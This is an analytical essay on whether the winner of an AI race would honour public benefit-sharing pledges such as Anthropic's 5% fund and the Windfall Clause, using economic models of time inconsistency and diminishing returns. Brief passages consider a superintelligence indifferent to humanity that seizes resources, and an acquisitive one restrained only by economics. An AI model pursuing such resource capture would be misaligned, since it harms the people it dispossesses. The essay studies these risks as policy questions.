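# Would abundance make the winner of the AI race keep its promise to share?

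## What is promised, and when does a promise enforce itself?

A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise by a company or state to pass on part of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made before anyone knows who will win the AI race. The leading developers have recently begun to make such pledges in public. In October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, the L.A. Times reported in *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads the rocket and AI company SpaceX, said he would give a SpaceX share to every child in America. According to Boston 25 News, in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have yet to settle how their schemes would work, how open they will be about them and who will choose the beneficiaries.

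A pledge to share matters most if one developer pulls so far ahead that no court, competitor or government can compel it to do anything, including share. According to the abundance argument, the promise would bind the developer anyway, because keeping it would cost so rich a winner almost nothing. Testing that argument requires knowing what the developer has promised and what it could mean for a promise to hold when nobody can enforce it.

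### From the race to the due date

At the start, when several developers or states are competing and none is sure of winning, each has something to gain by promising to share. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, gave one reason in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* (2020): people and countries credibly assured of gaining from advanced AI should be less likely to take destabilising action. A promise may also win over staff, customers and regulators.

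Then one competitor gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chooses. That competitor is now the AI winner, a company, state or other actor whose lead in advanced AI is so large that no one else can compel it. The promise falls due in full only at this point. If several developers instead stay roughly level, ordinary law and competition can still constrain them in many ways, and the question of whether a winner will keep its promise largely doesn't arise.

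If it does end this way, the people who relied on the promise can't undo what they have already done. Engineers have built the systems, and governments have held back from regulating or seizing them. Those who might have enforced the promise are also weaker. Courts need a state that can carry out their judgments, and rivals can discipline a firm only while customers can switch to them. Voters act through taxes and regulation, but in *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expect new taxes on AI profits to be much harder to introduce after a firm has made its fortune, because it could spend more on resisting them.

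Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when it is worth making today but worth breaking once it falls due. Mankiw (2006), in *Time Inconsistency*, gives the example of a professor who announces a final exam so that students will study. Once they have studied, the exam has served its purpose, and the professor could avoid a lot of marking by cancelling it. Students who expect this may not study.

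The idea entered economics with a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who won the Nobel Prize in 2004. In one of their cases, which is closer to the AI race than the exam is, a government pledges a tax cut to attract investment and withdraws it once investors have put their money in. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) stresses that the result holds even when policymakers have the same aims as the public. An AI winner could likewise break its promise without having lied, if it meant to share when it made the promise and its situation then changed.

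Mankiw's solution is a fixed rule that takes away the promiser's discretion. But the winner of the AI race is, by definition, someone whose discretion nobody else can take away. Unless the winner bound itself beforehand, in a way that still holds after it wins, the promise has to be self-enforcing.

That phrase has an established use. A self-enforcing agreement, as Telser defined it in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987), lasts only as long as each party believes that it does better by continuing than by ending it. No third party judges violations, and the injured side's one recourse is to end the deal. This works well enough between, say, a shopkeeper and a regular customer, because each wants something from the other next week. A winner whose machines supply it with everything it needs may lose nothing when the rest of the world walks away. So the term needs a stricter sense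 here: **a promise is self-enforcing if the winner's reasons for keeping it outweigh the full cost of keeping it, with no outside penalty counted.**

We call this the keeping condition. Outside penalties include fines, sanctions, boycotts and, as in Telser, the end of the deal. The full cost includes the money and whatever else the winner gives up by paying, such as rank or security. A low cost alone does not meet the condition, because a winner with no reason to keep its word will not spend even a dollar on it.

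### Four things a developer can promise

"Sharing the benefits" can mean many things. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, complain that both "sharing" and "benefits" remain nebulous and contested, and *Democratising AI* (2023) treats distributing profits as only one of several meanings of its title. The differences matter for the keeping condition because they determine what the winner has to give up.

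A fixed-amount pledge promises a set quantity, such as a guaranteed income of so many dollars a year for everyone alive. The sum may be enormous by present standards, but it does not grow with the winner's fortune. A percentage pledge promises a set share of whatever the winner gains, so the amount owed grows as the winner gets richer. Anthropic's 5% pledge is of this kind, and the percentage may also rise. *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026) reports that the fund would receive a further 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. However, the increase is at the board's discretion, so it is hardly a promise.

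Musk's offer is economically a small percentage pledge, although it sounds like a fixed amount. He offered one SpaceX share for each of about 73 million children, worth close to $11 billion in total at the share price that day. The number of shares is fixed, but if SpaceX became a thousand times more valuable, so would the gift. According to the L.A. Times, SpaceX went public at $135 a share, which valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion. On those figures the children would own a little over half of one percent of it.

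A developer can also promise technology or computing power, such as free use of its models or a reserved part of its data centres. Recipients can do things with these that they cannot do with money, possibly including things the giver would not want. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the bodies that distribute an AI fortune access to any AI system that might help the winner beat them in court.

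Power-sharing, finally, means giving others a say over decisions rather than goods or money. It differs from a percentage pledge, though people easily confuse them because ordinary shares carry votes. Owners can separate voting power from ownership. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power over certain matters, and an independent trust will control a majority of the board seats, as The Standard reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*. Someone could own a large share of such a company and have little influence over what it does. A real promise to share power would look more like the "Sovereign Automation Fund" that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own scheme. The fund would buy shares in AI companies and give some large group, perhaps everyone in the world, voting rights over those shares that no one could sell or surrender.

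### The Windfall Clause

The most fully worked-out pledge is the Windfall Clause. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom suggested that a firm could pay out its profits in the ordinary way up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute everything above that evenly among all of humanity. A country could likewise pledge to share with everyone any output beyond, say, 90% of the world's total. He thought adopting such a clause would cost a firm practically nothing, because any given firm is extremely unlikely ever to reach the ceiling. In his view, humanity would still gain a valuable guarantee, at least insofar as it could trust the commitments.

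O’Keefe and colleagues turned the suggestion into a design for a contract. A firm would sign in advance, and serious obligations would begin only if its yearly profits rose above about 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which would spend it for the common good. Their illustrative schedule works like income-tax brackets:

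| Yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. The share rises with profits, and on the same schedule a firm whose profits equalled half of gross world product would owe about 44% of them.

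For comparison, the profits of Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, were about 0.06% of gross world product. Unlike Bostrom's version, the schedule lets the firm keep at least half of every extra dollar, so it always gains by earning more. It also includes small payments when profits are well below the windfall level. These would get the firm used to paying and make it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. OpenAI's former cap on its investors' profits was a related idea.

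O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons a firm might sign, all familiar from corporate philanthropy. Signing may earn the firm goodwill among customers. It may also attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and perhaps let the firm pay them less. Governments may be slower to tax or expropriate a company that has promised their citizens a share. These benefits start when the firm signs, while the costs are decades away and will probably never arrive.

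The report also estimates what the promise would cost a firm with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion case in 2060 and owing $488.12 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are crude, but the example illustrates the time inconsistency. The low odds of a windfall keep the expected cost down at signing, but a firm that did reach the $5 trillion case would owe roughly 750 times that amount every year. They therefore call the project time-sensitive, since a firm that can already see a windfall coming has much less reason to sign. They also accept that a firm's readiness to sign is, if anything, evidence that it does not expect to win soon.

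### What a court could do about a breach

On paper, the Clause would be legally binding. American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they would enforce this one, either as an ordinary contract or because others had relied on it. They acknowledge that, although directors can lawfully sign while a windfall is remote and the expected cost is small, paying out hundreds of billions later might look like a breach of their duty to serve the company's interests. But they think courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, would still hold the company to the agreement.

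The more damaging criticism is that the injured party may have no adequate remedy, as English contract law illustrates. Suppose a developer breaks the agreement before any windfall arrives, perhaps by selling its technology to a buyer who never signed. The injured party can claim damages, but only for losses that both sides could see, when they signed, were "not unlikely", and courts disregard speculative chances. A judge may well consider it speculative that a firm is about to earn 1% of world output until the year it happens. The other remedy is specific performance, a court order to keep the promise. Courts tend to refuse it where money would be adequate compensation, and the Clause is a promise of money. They also refuse it where the promise was a pure gift by deed, or where the order would force the defendant to break a contract with an innocent third party.

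The developer can therefore either pay for certain or breach and risk having to pay the same amount or less, plus legal fees. Breach is cheaper unless the developer is almost sure to lose in court. O'Keefe and colleagues have a partial answer in the case of a sale. The price would itself count as profit under the Clause, so shareholders would lose by selling for less than the technology is worth. But this assumes that someone can enforce the Clause against the proceeds. Better drafting might help more. A court is more likely to order a developer to hand over unique shares than to pay cash, which favours pledges made in stock. Anthropic's pledge is in stock, but the fund that is to receive it will belong to Anthropic, and it is unclear whether any outsider could sue if the shares never arrived.

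All of this assumes a functioning court. A firm that owed money under the Clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it might outspend its opponents, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose protections such as choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor an ownership stake. These might be enough against a firm with 2% of the world's output, which is still subject to some government, but they could not compel an AI winner, which would pay only if it preferred to.

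## Why might abundance make sharing almost free?

People often break promises because keeping them has become expensive. A borrower, for example, defaults because she needs the money elsewhere. An AI winner might be so rich that this motive all but disappears. The abundance argument starts from that thought, and at its strongest it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI multiplies the resources that the winner controls by a hundred, a million or more.
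2. Giving other people what they need is a resource-satiable aim, meaning one that a limited quantity of resources satisfies almost completely.
3. So a minute share of the winner's resources is enough to give everyone what it promised.
4. So the winner has almost nothing to gain by breaking the promise.

If all this is right, the promise may seem to need no enforcement. The underlying idea is at least as old as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online summary of part of the book, Bostrom considered an economy in which machines have replaced human labour and the owners of capital receive all the income. A small fraction of the owners' wealth, given through charity or redistribution, might then support people who own nothing.

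### How much growth the argument needs

Under the heading "Cornucopia", *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a hypothetical economy so large that 5% of its output would give every human being $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. Paying $40,000 to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times the 2017 figure at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries.

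The world could not pay for this today, since $304 trillion is almost four times what it produced in 2017. But growth of 50 to 75 times takes about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years.

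The premise of enormous growth depends on how AI affects the growth rate. Bostrom and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence (AI that greatly outstrips human intellect) arrives, and ask what would follow.

Carl Shulman, who has long researched the economics of advanced AI, gives a physical reason to think there is room for such growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview about artificial general intelligence, he compares the roughly 10¹³ watts that humanity uses with the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would supply a thousand times as much energy as people use now, or about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if machines became as efficient as brains, each person's share could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains.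 The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

These figures describe an upper limit and don't show how quickly anyone would approach it. They suggest that a hundredfold expansion could fit on Earth, but a millionfold one would probably have to spread into space.

### Why a slight concern might be enough

An AI winner will have its own aims, and giving to others competes with them. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate why growth might settle this competition in favour of giving. They describe a social planner who cares mostly about what human consumers want and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country gets richer, cheap meat matters less, and the planner eventually discourages factory farming. A planner who cared more about animals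 would do so sooner, but once the country is rich enough, even slight concern leads to the same outcome. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never discourage it.

The general claim has three conditions. An aim benefits in this way if it has at least a little support, nobody directly opposes it, and it conflicts with stronger aims only over resources. Feeding the hungry probably meets these conditions, but arming them might not, because a ruler could object to their having weapons even if the weapons were free.

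The same reasoning applies to foreign aid. It hardly matters whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output or nothing. But if a state were so rich that 0.1% would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be enormous. If it were far richer still, it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in such a world avoiding a winner with no altruism matters more than raising the expected level of altruism. Suppose one possible winner would certainly give 0.1% of its resources, while another is equally likely to give 10% or nothing. On average the second gives fifty times as much. But if 0.1% is enough for everyone to live well, the first is far better, because the second leaves an even chance of widespread poverty. They call this small but reliable generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after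 the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity.

Bostrom and colleagues are arguing that such a future would be desirable, not predicting that a winner will be generous. They argue that many people alive today would prefer it, and that it would be a sensible hedge for anyone unsure which moral claims are true. They add that people who want to be generous, or merely "to not be a complete jerk", have reason to work towards it.

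They describe two ways an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over it, so that most causes have a supporter somewhere. Alternatively, a single extremely powerful actor could happen to be epsilon-magnanimous. Once one actor has won the AI race, only the second way is left, and the outcome depends on that actor's character.

### How much is enough?

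The planner example works because a rich country can pay the full price of animal welfare. Human needs may be harder to meet in full. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a scenario in which people own galaxies and even the poorest are rich by present standards. The post accepts that luxury has steeply diminishing returns, since a mansion's tenth bathroom adds little, but years of life may be different. If very advanced technology let people live for as long as their energy lasted, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises a related worry, that people confined to a tiny share of cosmic resources could never grow into minds as capable as the strongest AI systems.

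These objections don't apply to a promise of $40,000 a year and good healthcare, which a limited sum can pay for, but they show that what counts as "enough" depends on what technology makes possible. The LessWrong post points out that people in rich countries still die of poverty, for instance because they can't get medicine that others can. A winner could pay a fixed amount in full while its recipients died of conditions it could afford to cure. The premise that needs can be satisfied is most reliable for food, shelter and the medicine we know today, and much less reliable for a promise that everyone will share fully in whatever AI makes possible.

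### From "should" to "will"

Some writers go further than Bostrom and colleagues and expect the sharing to happen. In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that anyone who failed to get rich before AI took over all work would belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander told them they would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured everything. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander argued that his readers' worst case would be owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

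The joke drew strong reactions, and Alexander restated his case more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. He wrote that if the economy grows 100-fold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are today. If it grows a million-fold, 0.0001% would be enough. One percent of an economy 100 times as large as today's equals the whole of today's economy.

Divided equally among everyone alive in 2017, that year's world output comes to about $11,000 each. That would be a large rise in income for most people but a steep fall for Alexander's readers. The $40,000 income that Bostrom and colleagues describe is a higher standard. The table shows both calculations, using market exchange rates and a population of 7.6 billion.

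| Size of the economy compared with 2017 | Share equal to all of 2017's output | Share that pays everyone $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 375% |
| 75 times | 1.3% | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 0.0004% |

The choice of standard changes the answer by a factor of almost four, but growth matters far more. If the economy grows a million-fold, the share is tiny by either standard.

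Alexander says that Americans already give about 2% of their income to charity and that the government redistributes about 25%. Charity alone would therefore provide twice the share needed after 100-fold growth and 20,000 times the share needed after million-fold growth. Since many people getting rich from AI have said they are interested in giving, he expects the target to be reached.

The comparison is less reassuring for an AI winner than it looks. Governments raise their 25% by compulsion, and nobody can compel a winner. The 2% is voluntary, but it is an average over a great many people, so it hardly moves if one rich American gives nothing. If a single winner gives nothing, there is no one else to make up for it. Bostrom and colleagues worry about this case, and we can learn little about how likely it is from an average across many donors.

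Alexander cites Amodei's pledge as a reason for confidence but doesn't ask what would make Amodei keep it once he owned galaxies. He also assumes that much of today's economic order survives. Someone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth, he writes, and would need no charity. But *On owning galaxies* disputes that property rights will outlast the arrival of such powerful AI. If a winner can ignore any court, shares have value only while the winner chooses to honour them, so the saver depends on the winner's restraint much as a recipient of charity does.

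Alexander also warns that workers who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to make helping them cheap. He takes seriously the possibility of a coup by AI executives, but sees it more as a threat to freedom and democracy than as a cause of poverty. He was less sure in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he wrote only that "maybe" a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live like kings. He also gave a reason there to expect less redistribution in future: democracies share wealth partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly independent workers, and cheap AI labour removes that need.

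Governments already spend a significant share of output, in some places half of it. Shulman forecasts that if they kept doing so while total wealth rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, suggested that redistributing 1% of world output might let everyone live in luxury, and that whoever held power might do it because it would be "trivially cheap".

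Shulman thinks democracies would clearly share, because voters would demand it. He is much less confident about dictatorships. A ruler whose soldiers, police and workers are all machines no longer needs the population, so how people are treated depends largely on what the ruler wants. Shulman therefore doesn't rely on the low cost of sharing alone, and urges states to obtain commitments in advance and build the institutions and technical means to make sure that others follow through.

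### What AI executives have said

Elon Musk has come close to asserting the premises about growth and need. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he predicted that, "in the benign scenario", there would be more robots than people and nobody would be able to think of anything else to ask them for. Quartz (2026) quoted him as promising machines that would "saturate all human needs". But his prediction is about how much robots could produce, and their owners would decide whether to produce it for people who own no robots.

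Amodei has sounded more worried. In an essay published the same month, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Fortune (2026) reported. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each fortune is estimated at $3.7 billion, so the pledges total about $21 billion and would leave each founder with about $740 million. This illustrates the abundance argument's central point on a household scale, since each founder could give away most of a fortune and still have more than enough. But Amodei would have little reason for his warning if he thought abundance would lead to sharing by itself.

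### From cheap to self-enforcing

If all four premises are true, the winner has almost no reason to break its promise, but it may also have no reason to keep it.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, answers people who think powerful AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to spare that much is, in proportion, like asking the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could send the money without noticing, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky says Arnault would send it if he wanted to, but that depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his wealth. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until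 he was broke, he would make only about 2.2 billion payments, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

An AI winner run by human beings differs from this example in two ways. First, it would have pledged to share, which singles out one use of its money, whereas Arnault never promised anyone $77. Second, most people care at least slightly about strangers, whereas the machines Yudkowsky has in mind care nothing for humanity. These are good reasons to be more hopeful about a human winner. But both depend on what the winner values, and it would need those values however rich it was.

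So the argument needs a fifth premise: the promise meets the keeping condition. If *R* is the strength of the winner's reasons for keeping its word, *C* the cost in resources and *K* every other cost, that condition is

*R* > *C* + *K*.

Abundance can at best shrink *C* to almost nothing, and whether it does so depends partly on how the winner values additional wealth. But if *K* is large, the winner may break its promise even if keeping it would take no resources. The argument is strong where *K* is close to zero, because then even a faint sense of obligation is enough to make the winner share. Bostrom and colleagues call a winner with a faint, dependable willingness to give epsilon-magnanimous, so the abundance argument has to assume the generosity that they hope for.

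Self-interest might instead give the winner a reason to share. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economic ideas about what restrains powerful rulers to an acquisitive superintelligence. In the paper's model, surprisingly weak conditions are enough to keep the superintelligence from taking everything, even if it isn't kind. A winner that behaved this way would leave people with something, but it could be far less than they were promised.

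## Does keeping the promise get cheaper as the winner gets richer?

A payment that would bankrupt a small company might be trivial for a winner with a million times the resources. That depends on what else the winner could do with those resources and on whether the amount it owes has grown with its fortune. Some winners would be more tempted to break certain promises as they got richer.

### Measuring the cost

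Economists represent how much someone values different levels of wealth with a utility function, *u*, which assigns higher numbers to levels the person values more. Returns diminish when each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. For example, a first home can change someone's life, while a fifth hardly matters.

Suppose that the winner controls resources *W* when its promise falls due, and that it has promised to hand over *T*. If it breaks the promise it keeps *W*, and if it pays it has *W* − *T* left. The cost in resources, which we called *C* in the keeping condition, is the difference in utility:

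*C* = *u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − *T*).

This leaves out *K*, which covers anything the winner would lose in status, safety or control. As *W* grows, *T* stays the same under a fixed-amount pledge and rises in proportion under a percentage pledge.

The table compares a fixed payment of 10 units with a payment of 10%, for four kinds of winner. The two promises are identical when the winner has 100 units. A linear winner values every extra unit as much as the last. The other three have diminishing returns, which set in faster further down the table. In the bottom row, the winner's utility is always negative and rises towards a ceiling of zero without reaching it.

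| Winner's utility | What it owes | Cost at *W* = 100 | Cost at *W* = 10,000 | Cost at *W* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *u* = *W* | 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear, *u* = *W* | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Square root, *u* = √*W* | 10 units | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Square root, *u* = √*W* | 10% | 0.51 | 5.1 | 51 |
| Logarithmic, *u* = ln *W* | 10 units | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
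| Logarithmic, *u* = ln *W* | 10% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| With a ceiling, *u* = −1/*W* | 10 units | 0.0011 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000001 |
| With a ceiling, *u* = −1/*W* | 10% | 0.0011 | 0.000011 | 0.00000011 |

Utility has no natural unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The table does not imply that paying bothers a winner with linear utility more than one with logarithmic utility.

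For the three winners with diminishing returns, the utility lost by making the fixed payment falls towards zero as wealth grows. A logarithmic winner loses about 10/*W*, so each hundredfold increase in its wealth divides the loss by about a hundred. The linear winner loses 10 however rich it is. The keeping condition compares that loss with the winner's reasons for paying, which need not grow with its wealth, so the promise may be no easier to keep even when 10 is a tiny share of its fortune.

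A percentage pledge, by contrast, gets no easier to keep as a winner with logarithmic utility gets richer. If its wealth is *W* and it pays 10%, it loses ln *W* − ln(0.9*W*) in utility. The *W* cancels out, leaving −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If keeping its word is worth 0.2 to this winner, it will pay whether it has 100 units or a million, and if keeping its word is worth only 0.05, it will break the promise in both cases. The loss depends only on the share, and is 0.01 for 1%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. A winner that values keeping its word at 0.2 would pay any share up to about 18%.

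A square-root winner also has diminishing returns, yet it loses a hundred times more utility by giving away 10% when it has a million units than when it has 100. Giving away half of a fortune undoes its last doubling. Each doubling is worth the same to a logarithmic winner, more than the one before to a square-root winner, and half as much as the one before to the winner with a ceiling. The utility lost to a percentage pledge therefore becomes negligible only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically. When they do, even a very demanding promise can come to require little sacrifice. At a million units, the winner with a ceiling could give away 99% and lose 0.0001 in utility, less than a tenth of what it lost by giving away 10% when it had 100.

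The abundance argument, as we stated it, assumes that a limited quantity of resources can meet other people's needs. If so, keeping a pledge to give a fixed amount would be a small sacrifice for most winners. Keeping a pledge to give a percentage would be a small sacrifice only if the winner's own aims could also be almost fully met with limited resources, which is a much stronger assumption.

The Windfall Clause makes the promise even harder to keep, because its rates rise with profits. If a firm's utility is the logarithm of each year's profit, paying lowers its utility by about 0.10 in O'Keefe and colleagues' $5 trillion example, and by about 0.57 if its profits equal half of gross world product. The firm is far richer in the second case, but it would also gain more than five times as much utility by breaking its promise.

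### A good deal that is still worth breaking

Before a race ends, diminishing returns give the competitors a strong reason to promise each other large shares. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1. Alternatively, they can agree now to take 5,000 each, whoever wins.

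Both sides value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. An even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 unit is therefore as good as a certain 100 units. The deal offers 5,000 units, which is 50 times as much. Either side should accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, or 1% of the total.

Now suppose both sides sign and one wins, so that it holds 10,000 units and owes 5,000. Handing over the 5,000 would lower its utility by ln 10,000 − ln 5,000, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. Signing raised each side's expected utility by much more, ln 50 or about 3.9, but that gain came from protection against losing. The winner no longer needs that protection, so it is better off keeping everything.

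A larger prize doesn't help. If the winner's prize were a million times bigger and the loser were still left with 1 unit, the gamble would be as good as a certain 100,000 units, and an equal split would give each side 5 billion. The deal would be 50,000 times as good as the gamble instead of 50 times. After the race, though, the winner would still gain exactly ln 2 by reneging. **In this example abundance makes the promise far more attractive to sign and no easier to keep.**

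If returns diminish more slowly, abundance makes the promise harder to keep. In another of Forethought's examples, two people with square-root utility have even odds of being the one who gets 100 units while the other gets 25. By agreeing to pool their resources, they guarantee themselves 62.5 each and raise their expected utility from 7.5 to about 7.9. Once the outcome is known, the lucky one must hand over 37.5 units, which lowers her utility by about 2.1, five times the expected utility she gained by agreeing. If all the amounts were a hundred times larger, she would gain ten times as much utility by refusing.

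The room for a deal also shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. Forethought measures it as the share of total resources left over after each side gets just enough to prefer the deal to the race. At even odds, 98% is left over. This falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 9% when that chance is 99%. Both sides would accept an equal split until one side's chance exceeds about 92%, and at 99% the leader would insist on at least 91% of the total. A leader certain to win would have no selfish reason to agree to share.

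Forethought does not expect the winner to share out of goodwill. It accepts that a power confident that it could take most of the resources would have a strong selfish reason to defect, and that sanctions or a damaged reputation would no longer deter it. It suggests that the two powers might grow in step, so that neither could win by a single betrayal. They could also install AI systems that would punish their own side for cheating, or build a joint military force to police the agreement. Growing in step would prevent either power from winning the AI race. The other arrangements would have to be in place before the race ended and remain beyond the winner's control afterwards. Forethought is unsure whether any of this is possible, though it is more hopeful than not.

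### Staying in during the race

An earlier model seems more encouraging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that firms that have signed a windfall clause would rarely want to leave it, even after learning who is ahead.

In their model, firms race to build a transformative AI system and can go faster by neglecting safety. The more the winner has neglected safety, the more likely it is that a disaster destroys the value of the prize for everyone. If all the firms have promised to donate part of the prize, coming first matters less to them, so they take more care. In a typical race between two firms, both therefore do better by promising to give away the whole prize, if a dollar donated to good causes is worth at least 60 cents to them. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so firms will accept a pledge even if they value the donations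 less.

A leader halfway through the race would stay in the pledge because leaving would worsen its prospects. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to it, and that without a pledge it would cut so many corners that it had only an even chance of avoiding disaster. Its prospects without a pledge are then worth 0.5. Suppose also that it values a donated dollar at 60 cents. On Bova and colleagues' formulas, a pledge of 62.5% of the winnings is just enough to make it choose complete safety. It then keeps winnings worth 0.375 and values its donations at another 0.375, so its prospects are worth 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it left.

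But a firm gains from the pledge because it makes the race safer, and once the race is safely over, keeping the pledge adds no more safety. At that point the firm gets 0.75 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. The firm's payoff in the model is proportional to the prize, so the winner is linear, and a prize a thousand times larger makes reneging a thousand times more rewarding. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might break its promise, but they leave this out of the model and argue that firms with so much to gain from a pledge will look for credible ways to commit themselves. Their result is good evidence that a rational firm would stay in the pledge while disaster was still possible, but it is little evidence of what the firm would do after winning.

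### Who would always want more?

So much depends on whether an AI winner would be close to linear in money, valuing each extra dollar about as much as the last. Few people are linear about money spent on their own comfort, since one person can use only so many houses. A company that maximises profit is linear in money by definition, but the people who run it may care about their own comfort and about other things that profit can buy. Those other things could make the winner's returns diminish slowly.

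Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a hopeful argument that people's selfish wants usually run into diminishing returns quickly, while their altruistic aims do so slowly or not at all. If so, a very rich winner with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly all of any additional money on doing good.

Forethought accepts the mechanism but denies that it favours altruism in particular. An extremely rich winner would put further wealth towards whichever of his aims is slowest to run into diminishing returns, and that aim could be selfish. He might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. He might also collect galaxies the way other people collect coins, or build ever more shrines to himself.

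A winner can lose more by keeping a percentage pledge as it gets richer. It might value its own comfort logarithmically and also have a pet cause, where each unit it spends adds 0.0001 to its utility. Until it has 10,000 units, it spends everything on itself. After that, an extra unit of comfort would add less than 0.0001, so every further unit goes to the cause. At 10,000 units, giving away 10% lowers the winner's utility by the usual 0.105. At a million units, the 100,000 it owes would all come out of the cause, lowering its utility by 10, nearly a hundred times as much. The cause, which had no effect on the winner's spending below 10,000 units, is now its main reason to break the pledge.

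The fixed payment of 10 units does better on this test. What the winner loses by paying it falls to 0.001 and no further, because the winner can always find another use for the money worth 0.0001 a unit. Strictly speaking, diminishing returns make a fixed amount negligible only if the value of an extra unit keeps falling towards zero. But 0.001 is still very low, and a faint sense of obligation could easily outweigh it.

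An altruistic winner is not necessarily more likely to keep its promise. If its cause is the welfare of the people it promised to share with, it gives up nothing by keeping the promise. But if it wants to fill space with as many happy lives as possible, every star it gives to people alive today is one it can't use to support the much larger number of people it hopes to create. Even a wholly unselfish winner could therefore see giving away 10% as an enormous loss.

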